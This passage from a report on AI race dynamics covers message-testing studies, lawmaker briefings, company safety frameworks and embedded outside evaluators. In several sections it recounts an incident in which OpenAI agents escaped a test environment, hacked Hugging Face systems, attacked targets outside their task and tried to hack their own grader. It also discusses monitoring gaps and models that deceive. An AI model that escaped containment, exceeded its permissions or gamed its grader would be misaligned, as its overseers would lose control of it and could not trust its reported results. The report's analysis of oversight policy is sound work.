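
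### Explaining what AI is

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran the largest set of message experiments. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers 8,255 participants, 7,867 of whom took part in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. Each experiment had a control group that read no message.

The design is strong, but the messages were about bias in AI. Some blamed society for failing to regulate AI and others blamed the government. Some appealed to fairness, rights or justice, some described a better future, and some criticised the present. FrameWorks then measured how well people understood bias, which policies they supported, and whether they believed government, companies or society could solve the problem.

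The second experiment divided 2,931 people among 12 messages and a control group, or about 225 people each if the groups were equal. Groups that small would probably not reveal an effect as small as the one in the arms race experiment.

A smaller part of the project did test understanding. FrameWorks asked 250 people nine questions about AI, showed them one of five definitions, and then asked again. All five definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. People's answers improved, and 21% said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions also made people less likely to think of AI as conscious. However, everyone saw a definition, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice.

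This is useful for explaining loss of control, because people may assume that an AI must be conscious or evil to act against its developers' wishes. But a definition that suited discussions of bias in 2022 could make a warning about a race harder to follow, because someone who thinks of AI as a pattern-finder may wonder how it could escape anyone's control. An explanation of the danger probably has to mention that current systems carry out long tasks on their own.

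### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

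Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction, did worst. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

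This method is good at ranking messages but can't show whether any of them works. Because people have to choose between messages, the results only show how persuasive each one is relative to the others, and all of them could be persuasive, or none. There was no control group, and nobody checked later whether respondents signed anything. A single message can also distort the result for a theme. Mental health, for example, scored badly largely because people disliked one line about an AI therapist that had made someone doubt what was real.

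Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, though they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI. Most people in the Politico poll took the idea of extinction seriously, so the ranking doesn't mean that people reject it. They may believe it but not know what to do about it.

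None of the six themes was about a race, so the study can't show how a message about one would rank. The most popular theme also had a problem. People in the focus groups worried about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules, which would also protect against catastrophe. They admit that it might lead only to something like age limits on chatbots. Compulsory testing for every company would reduce the temptation to cut corners on safety, but age limits would not.

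### A story that moves from present harms to future ones

A communicator can cover both everyday harms and catastrophe, beginning with one and leading up to the other. The research firm Engagious tried this in July and August 2026 with groups of conservative and liberal men and women, as it reports in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing.

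The story that worked best began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. After that, it turned to future dangers from people who use AI to gain control over others and from AI itself. It ended with specific government measures, including federal testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

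In the first round, the script relied on warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, the script used the Hugging Face incident instead, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

The incident may not explain all of the improvement. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber, and acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. The second round also took place later. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants, the size of the effect or the sponsor, so the tests are better for generating ideas than for confirming them.

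People in the first round supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who only wants those measures may not need to convince anyone that AI could escape human control. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation".

The story doesn't explain why companies that fear AI keep building it. One of its measures, stricter controls on chip exports, would suit people who want to win a race as well as those who want to slow it. Some conservative men themselves raised the concern that China would keep building AI if the United States held back. Most of them supported a binding international agreement.

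A vivid crisis scenario might make the dangers of a race easier to grasp. In a pilot with 42 members of an online group, about half first imagined being an American president who had to decide whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough there. They then rated future cooperation as more likely than the others did. For example, they gave mutual inspections of AI laboratories a 28% chance, compared with 23% among the others. A later pilot of about 40 people used a similar scenario and found no clear effect on support for cooperation. Both samples are too small to settle whether the scenario works. The exercise also has a drawback, since 38% of those who read the scenario in the first pilot chose to attack.

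The table lists the message studies from the strongest design to the weakest.

| Study | People | Comparison | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe | 2,000 | Random groups, including a control group | Support for military AI and for cooperation with China |
| FrameWorks Institute | 7,867 | Random groups, including a control group | Understanding of bias, support for rules, belief that a solution is possible |
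| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Messages ranked against each other | Which message seemed most likely to prompt action |
| Engagious | Not given | Two versions of a script in separate rounds | Reactions while listening, support for rules |

None of these studies asked people to explain why a competitor might take risks it would prefer to avoid, which is what Intelligence Rising tries to teach its players.

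### Briefing legislators

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial that tested messages about an AI race on legislators. The best-documented outreach to politicians is by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence. Its staff have briefed politicians in Britain, Canada and the United States.

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that more than 80% of the parliamentarians in the first British meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from using a chatbot for simple tasks. One assistant said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those weren't very good.

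ControlAI asked the politicians to sign a public statement. The statement cited experts' warnings of extinction, said that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Parliamentary staff had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but one in three politicians in those early meetings signed.

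This is consistent with the poor showing of extinction in the message test, because a 45-minute conversation leaves time for questions, and politicians who accept a meeting may already be more open to the subject. García Martínez found that it helped to begin with the list of scientists and executives who had signed an earlier warning, because the claim no longer came from a stranger. When politicians suspected the executives of hype, she pointed to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely. Engagious' conservatives were unimpressed by the executives' warnings alone, so it may be important to include both groups.

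In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that one parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that, García Martínez brought up practical steps earlier in each meeting.

By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed. lgonza calculates in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that 48.5% of those who hadn't already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. Just over 160 meetings would then have led to roughly 80 signatures, so about a third of the total seem to have come in some other way. García Martínez noticed that recruitment became easier after the first 40 to 50 supporters, because politicians introduced colleagues and felt safer joining people they trusted. The explanation itself may therefore account for only part of the success.

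lgonza compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British ones. One of the most similar, Zero Hour, won the support of 246 parliamentarians for a climate bill in about five and a half years, around half ControlAI's yearly rate. But lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, as the assessment discloses. Signing is also easier than changing the law. In March 2026, 11 MPs backed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but Parliament hadn't considered it by early May.

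The statement doesn't mention a race, so signing it doesn't show that a politician understands one. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that if an AI system was too dangerous, the company's board would stop it. She suggested asking in reply whether boards always prevent harm. A more direct answer would be to explain the race, in which a company whose board stops a project may lose the market to a competitor that continues.

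### Answering "China won't stop"

García Martínez's accounts of the British briefings don't discuss the objection about China. That objection is much harder to avoid in Washington, where ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. In June 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Samm Sacks told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that people could get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

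Stanford HAI's *AI Reshapes Global Power* (2025) describes a training programme for 24 congressional staff at which expert panellists said the United States must sharpen its competitive edge against China.

*Meeting Cheat Sheet* gives volunteers who meet American legislators a scripted answer. It says that everyone loses if any country creates uncontrolled superintelligence, that the START treaties limited nuclear weapons during a bitter rivalry, and that a treaty can be written to take effect only when enough countries have joined.

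The last point is the most useful, because it means that no country has to hold back alone. The first will persuade only officials who think loss of control is likely. START is an imperfect comparison because it limited missiles, which are easier to count than AI capabilities. The guide also tells volunteers that experts put the risk at no less than 10%, but many experts give lower figures. An official who discovers this may stop trusting the rest of what the volunteers say.

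Mark Beall, by contrast, accepted that there was a race when he testified to the House committee on competition with China in June 2025. "We're not in one AI race with China – we're in two," he told members (Beall 2025). The first was the familiar contest for economic and military advantage. The second was towards superintelligence, and *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes a summary in which Beall calls it a race of "humanity against time".

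The distinction seems to have made an impression. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether Americans should worry about China or Russia losing control of their own systems, and Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many members. Tokuda's question is a good sign because she treated a rival's accident as an American problem. But two reactions at one hearing can't show that the approach works. Some officials may also remember only that there are two races with China and want to win both.

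A real incident may get more attention than any argument. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident. But officials may have quite different worries about AI. At a private discussion described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, House members asked about leaks of government data, fake pornography, energy use, and military AI that might refuse to take lethal action on moral grounds.

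### A plain explanation

The following explanation of a race is about 150 words long and assumes no knowledge of AI.

> AI companies are building systems that can carry out long tasks without supervision. In 2026 one of OpenAI's systems escaped from a test and hacked other computers. Finding such faults takes time, and a company that stops to look for them may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't. So each company is tempted to test less than it would if it had no rivals, even if its leaders are worried. Governments face the same temptation when each expects the others to hurry. But an AI that nobody could control would endanger the country that built it as well as everyone else. No company or country can remove this pressure by slowing down alone, but they could slow down together if each could check what the others were doing. A first step would be a law requiring independent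 safety tests of every company's most powerful systems before release.

| Choice | Reason for it | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Describe AI as something that acts | FrameWorks Institute found that people's understanding improved after they read a definition | It tested definitions based on patterns in data, not this one |
| Use a real incident | Engagious found the danger became more believable | Other parts of the script changed too |
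| Explain the temptation to test less | Formal models and the tile-guessing experiment suggest that it is real | Whether readers follow the reasoning |
| Leave out extinction | It came last in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues | It didn't stop many British politicians from signing |
| Leave out China | Naming it sometimes weakens support for caution in polls | An official may bring it up anyway |
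| Say that uncontrolled AI endangers its builder | *Meeting Cheat Sheet* uses this point to answer the China objection | Nobody seems to have measured its effect |
| End with a specific law | Both parties support reviews before release, and conservatives in the dial tests preferred specific measures | Whether people then forget the need for agreement between countries |

Messages about jobs and children are missing here, even though they did best in the message test. They would give people more reasons to worry about AI but wouldn't help them understand an AI race. A campaigner collecting signatures might well start with them.

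The greatest risk is that readers of the explanation will decide their own country should hurry. A researcher could test whether this happens by giving one group the full text, another the text without the sentence about uncontrolled AI, and a third nothing. Everyone would then say whether their country should speed up, and answer questions such as why a worried company might keep going and what its rivals would probably do if it stopped. Each group would need about 600 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the 2019 experiment.

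## How AI companies behave under competition

The executives who warn about an AI race also run the companies in it, so we can compare what they say with what they do. The companies' written policies are a good place to start, because some state what the company will do if a rival is less careful.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. It lists those capabilities, such as helping novices make bioweapons, and the safeguards the company would need before releasing a model that had them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and other leading companies followed, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts. The frameworks were voluntary, and each company could rewrite its own.

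OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework revision that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce any change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 framework had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer was already creating a serious danger, lowering its own safeguards would add little to that danger. It promised to press the American government for regulation if it lowered them.

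These clauses work like the copying strategies in the laboratory races. They may discourage a rival from cutting corners, because the rival can expect to lose any advantage it gains. But the company that would benefit from relaxing its safeguards also decides whether the condition has been met, and it may know little about what its rival has done. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the accompanying documents. DeepSeek may have skipped the tests or not published the results. Transformer pointed out that either way, the omission strengthened the argument for American companies to cut corners too.

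The reasoning about small additions to risk also fails when several companies use it. Suppose a careless developer has created a 10% chance of disaster, and every other company that relaxes its safeguards adds 2 percentage points. If five companies do so, each considering its own contribution small, together they double the risk to 20%.

Anthropic has also dropped promises that didn't depend on rivals. In 2023 it said it would define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, its policy described the capabilities that would require the fourth level only in broad terms and lacked the detailed warning tests it had promised. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked.

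The third version of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in 2026, separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the critic Nathan Calvin as saying that this version abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this is a much weaker promise than a written rule with tests attached.

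A company can have good reasons to rewrite an early policy, so these changes don't prove that competition weakened it. The conditional clauses are better evidence, because in them the companies themselves cite a rival's behaviour as a reason to take less care.

### An accident and two warnings

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents as a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its performance. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less serious incidents.

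Outsiders had little time to find out what went wrong. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers from non-profit organisations, two of them from the evaluation group METR, spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left most of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one of the researchers described as often wrong or overconfident.

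An accident doesn't by itself show that a company was hurrying, since a company without rivals could have made the same mistake. When California sued OpenAI in November, its attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and blamed them on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). This is still an allegation, but a trial could bring out internal documents that would be far better evidence than anything now public.

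Also in July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, even though AI might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control. This is a firsthand description of the collective action problem that earlier sections inferred from models and games. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole frontier.

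In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation. He was concerned that AI companies were putting competition ahead of safety, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. His view carries some weight because he worked at two rival companies, but people who resign over safety are not a random sample of staff.

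### The September essay and the replies

Amodei published his essay a few days later, on 12 September, and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

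He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

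Anthropic committed only to the first step, which was to let outsiders watch it, and did not agree to slow down before its competitors did. We would expect this from a company that thinks it would lose a lot by holding back alone.

Amodei also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. Current models can do both, and he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

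Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay the same day and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path, although the details needed work, and connected it to his company's proposal for an industry standards body. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of organisations control AI.

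OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before giving the model to a limited group of users, and it reportedly put its largest planned training run on hold while it prepared new safeguards. This shows that a frontier developer can stop for a while even in a close race. But OpenAI was responding to misbehaviour by its own agents, so the pause doesn't show that it would stop because of a danger that hadn't yet caused it trouble.

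Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

### Calling for a slowdown while speeding up

On 5 November METR reported on an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Since October 2025, scores on capability tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (likely range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speedup to help from AI and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models since July, the last in September or October.

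METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's risk report understated the acceleration in AI development, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes.

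The findings are consistent with Amodei having meant what he wrote. Most of the acceleration happened before his essay, and METR's study ended about six weeks after it. He had also said that pacing would not mean halting training. The company may have thought the pace was dangerous and kept it up because its rivals were doing the same.

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require every frontier developer to assess the risks of its models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also regulate the pace of frontier development, including by limiting speed so that AI couldn't fully take over building its successors. He wrote that Anthropic had begun following parts of the framework voluntarily.

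He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. That is hard to reconcile with a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which Calvin said would have overridden significant parts of state law.

The following table compares what the companies said about slowing down with what they are known to have done.

| Company | What its leader said | What it did |
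|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The industry must slow down | Admitted METR with near-employee access; continued training faster models |
| OpenAI | Agreed, and promised employee-like access | Paused one training run and reportedly delayed another; admitted four assessors with narrower access |
| Google DeepMind | The essay points to the right path | Google signed the accord |
| SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Signed the accord as xAI |

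### Letting evaluators in

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has ongoing access to a developer's models and processes, much as an employee does. Amodei called embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Outsiders usually see a model only when it is nearly ready for release, but an embedded evaluator could see how the company trained it, what went wrong and whether staff followed the safety policy.

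Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, desks and access to internal tools in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access roughly matches that of the company's own risk assessors, except that they cannot see customer data, legally protected information or model designs. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the designs because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share them when the risk justifies it. Other evaluators get less favorable terms, and the biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

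On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's own safety tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

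The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI arrangements whose terms are best documented.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Pledged as ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools similar to those of the company's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and related records |
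| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, outside the protected subjects | With staff OpenAI has approved; others need its involvement | With researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI must confirm claims based on staff conversations, unless Apollo can establish them independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

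Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. A safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

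OpenAI hasn't yet kept the promise Altman made in September. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said that evaluators had to negotiate for small improvements in access while he was there. OpenAI accused the three of a breach of trust, which they deny, so they are not neutral witnesses. But Transluce's published terms support his complaint.

OpenAI's terms are still more open than they were a year earlier. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Apollo and Transluce now control their own conclusions, and both can disclose how OpenAI's restrictions affected them. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and didn't get.

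Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have resisted openness at first. As recently as 5 October, they were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, The Indian Express). Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals, so competition was limiting a transparency measure meant to make the race safer.

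### Could an evaluator reassure a rival?

A good evaluator could tell a company's rival whether the company is keeping its promises without revealing how it trains its models. How confident the rival can be in the answer depends on what the evaluator is likely to miss. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the company is keeping to an agreed limit, and that evaluators would clear 95% of companies that were. If evaluators with little access would also clear 30% of companies that were cheating, a clean report would raise the rival's confidence to 76%. If they would clear only 5% of cheating companies, it would rise to 95%. In the stag hunt example where holding back alone meant subjugation, each side needed to be about 86% sure that the other would hold back, so only the evaluators with the 5% error rate would be good enough.

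None of the four assessments by evaluators at OpenAI yet checks whether the company is following its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR's role at Anthropic is broader, but Anthropic hasn't yet agreed to any limit on its pace that METR could check.

Redactions make a report less useful to both rivals and the public. METR was free to publish the main conclusions of its study of Anthropic's acceleration, which was separate from the embedded programme. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he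 said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

That second reason is consistent with the formal models, in which news about a competitor's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Even the published part of METR's report could have this effect, since every rival could learn from it that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. A report on whether Anthropic had followed its safety rules would have been less likely to make rivals hurry.

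The companies discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but it could also make evaluators less useful, because no single person could compare two companies by the same standard. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Clubic reports that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work.

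### The race to the top

Anthropic justifies competing at the frontier partly by what it calls a "race to the top". As Amodei describes it, a company shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, and rivals copy those practices to attract staff and customers. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

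There is some evidence that other developers copy Anthropic's safety practices. They wrote safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and Altman promised embedded evaluators the same day Amodei proposed them. But both steps were voluntary, and OpenAI's evaluators got less access than Anthropic's. Companies might also have adopted these practices for other reasons, such as government pressure. thezvi also warns that job candidates may praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

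The main objection is that leading by example requires staying near the front. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Calvin's list of grievances includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up research, and Anthropic's comment, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place".

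This is close to the "Saviour's Trap", in which several companies each think they are the safest, so each speeds up for the sake of safety. thezvi adds that if Anthropic's practices are inadequate, then even if others copy them, the world gets a faster race without sufficient protection.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He mentions delaying its Mythos model, aggressively filtering requests about biology and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi, who is often critical of the company, agrees that such decisions required substantial sacrifices. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced if Anthropic had never existed, or had stayed a year behind the leaders, so examples of good behaviour can't show that its strategy reduces risk overall.

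### Who should set the pace?

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that companies shouldn't be deciding this at all. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Karpf points out that the law requires bank supervisors, and that banks face heavy fines. An evaluator invited by a company can't punish it, and the company can withdraw the invitation.

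Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators doing similar work alongside its employees for a fraction of the pay will be tempted to apply. He likens the arrangement to the one between the auditor Arthur Andersen and its client Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

The companies and evaluators have partly addressed this problem. METR takes no payment for its work, although developers give it free use of their models, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. But these measures give evaluators no power over a company that ignores them.

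The September essay asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier developer, and the November one proposed a law and rejected self-regulation as a complete solution. Karpf therefore goes too far when he describes Amodei as wanting the industry to regulate itself. His stronger point is that Amodei tends to support rules requiring what Anthropic already does. A law based on one company's practices would burden that company the least, and its rivals might reasonably suspect that this was the purpose.

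Even a voluntary evaluator can change what a company does. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, they found that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI later said that it now monitors every such run of its most capable models. OpenAI had good reason to listen because it had just had an embarrassing accident. A finding that required it to delay a profitable model would be a harder test of an evaluator's influence.

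### The obstacle in competition law

Amodei's second step, in which companies agree on limits to their pace, might be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and courts generally treat an agreement that does nothing but restrict output as illegal, whatever the reason for it. If the three leading developers agreed to release only one new model each per year, customers would have less choice and might pay more, just as they would under an ordinary cartel.

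Good intentions might not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and the engineers couldn't replace its judgement with their own. A court could reject a safety argument from AI companies for the same reason, though there is no close precedent for an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

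Other forms of cooperation are legally safer. Courts usually judge common technical standards by weighing their benefits against any harm to competition, so companies could probably agree on how to test models more easily than on when to release them. They can also jointly ask the government for a law requiring every company to slow down. If it passed, they wouldn't need an agreement with one another.

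Amodei therefore wanted the government to waive competition law for some kinds of coordination. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Both positions are reasonable, because a company can admit evaluators or publish its safety methods by itself, but a mutual limit on training requires an agreement. A company that would rather not slow down can also use the legal uncertainty as an excuse.

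A broad waiver would have its own risks. Amodei says coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, which appeals more to the companies now in front than to a newcomer trying to catch up. Nadella had this worry about a handful of organisations, although Microsoft has its own commercial reasons for wanting an open market. A government could reduce the danger by approving specific safety measures while still forbidding agreements on prices or customers.

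### Why this warning travelled further

In 2023, Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and much of the industry rejected it. In 2026, the leaders of several competing companies backed a slowdown within days.

The Hugging Face incident probably helped, because Amodei could point to something that had already happened. The warning also came from a different source. A company that asks for a slowdown while ahead can't easily be accused of trying to catch up, and when its rivals agree, the warning no longer looks like one firm's attempt to gain advantage. The 1,171 employees had also made it easier for executives to speak, since their own senior researchers had said much the same in public.

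But the warning spread more among executives and officials than among the public, whose opinion of the pace of AI had hardly changed since February. Many people who heard it questioned the motive, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and was expected to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion. Karpf thought Amodei was sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public". The shares began trading on 19 November, according to the Associated Press.

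A coming share sale can make a company's warning about its product more or less believable. Telling investors that the product might become uncontrollable could lower the share price, which suggests that the speaker means it. But the price could also rise if investors hear that the product is powerful enough to threaten civilisation. Readers could see Amodei's essay as responsible or as advertising, depending on whether they already trusted him.

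The other executives had interests too. On the day he endorsed the essay, Altman told Fortune that it would be ill-advised for OpenAI to go public in 2026, given concerns about safety. He may have given up very little, because his finance chief had already told staff that a listing could come as early as 2027. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Musk was selling data centre capacity to Anthropic.

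Communicators should ask insiders what they have given up as well as what they believe. Coxon left his job, which is easier to take seriously than a three-word post.

It is much harder to say why the companies responded. The accident, the faster progress, the employees' statement, the resignation and the essay all came within about ten weeks, while two of the companies were thinking about selling shares. No similar industry went through only one of these things, so their effects are hard to separate. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks before Amodei's essay, so the essay may have revealed an existing agreement rather than created one.

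OpenAI's pause could mean that competitive pressure is weaker than models of AI races suggest, or that only a serious accident can overcome it. Better evidence would come from a company that had a finished AI model and a safety concern but no recent scandal, while a rival was already selling an equally good one.

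## What the United States and China have done

The third step in Amodei's plan was for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. American and Chinese officials had already been discussing the dangers of AI on and off since 2023. So far they have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about accidents and to leave certain military decisions to people. They have not agreed to slow AI development, and none of their agreements has required much trust.

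### Geneva and Peru

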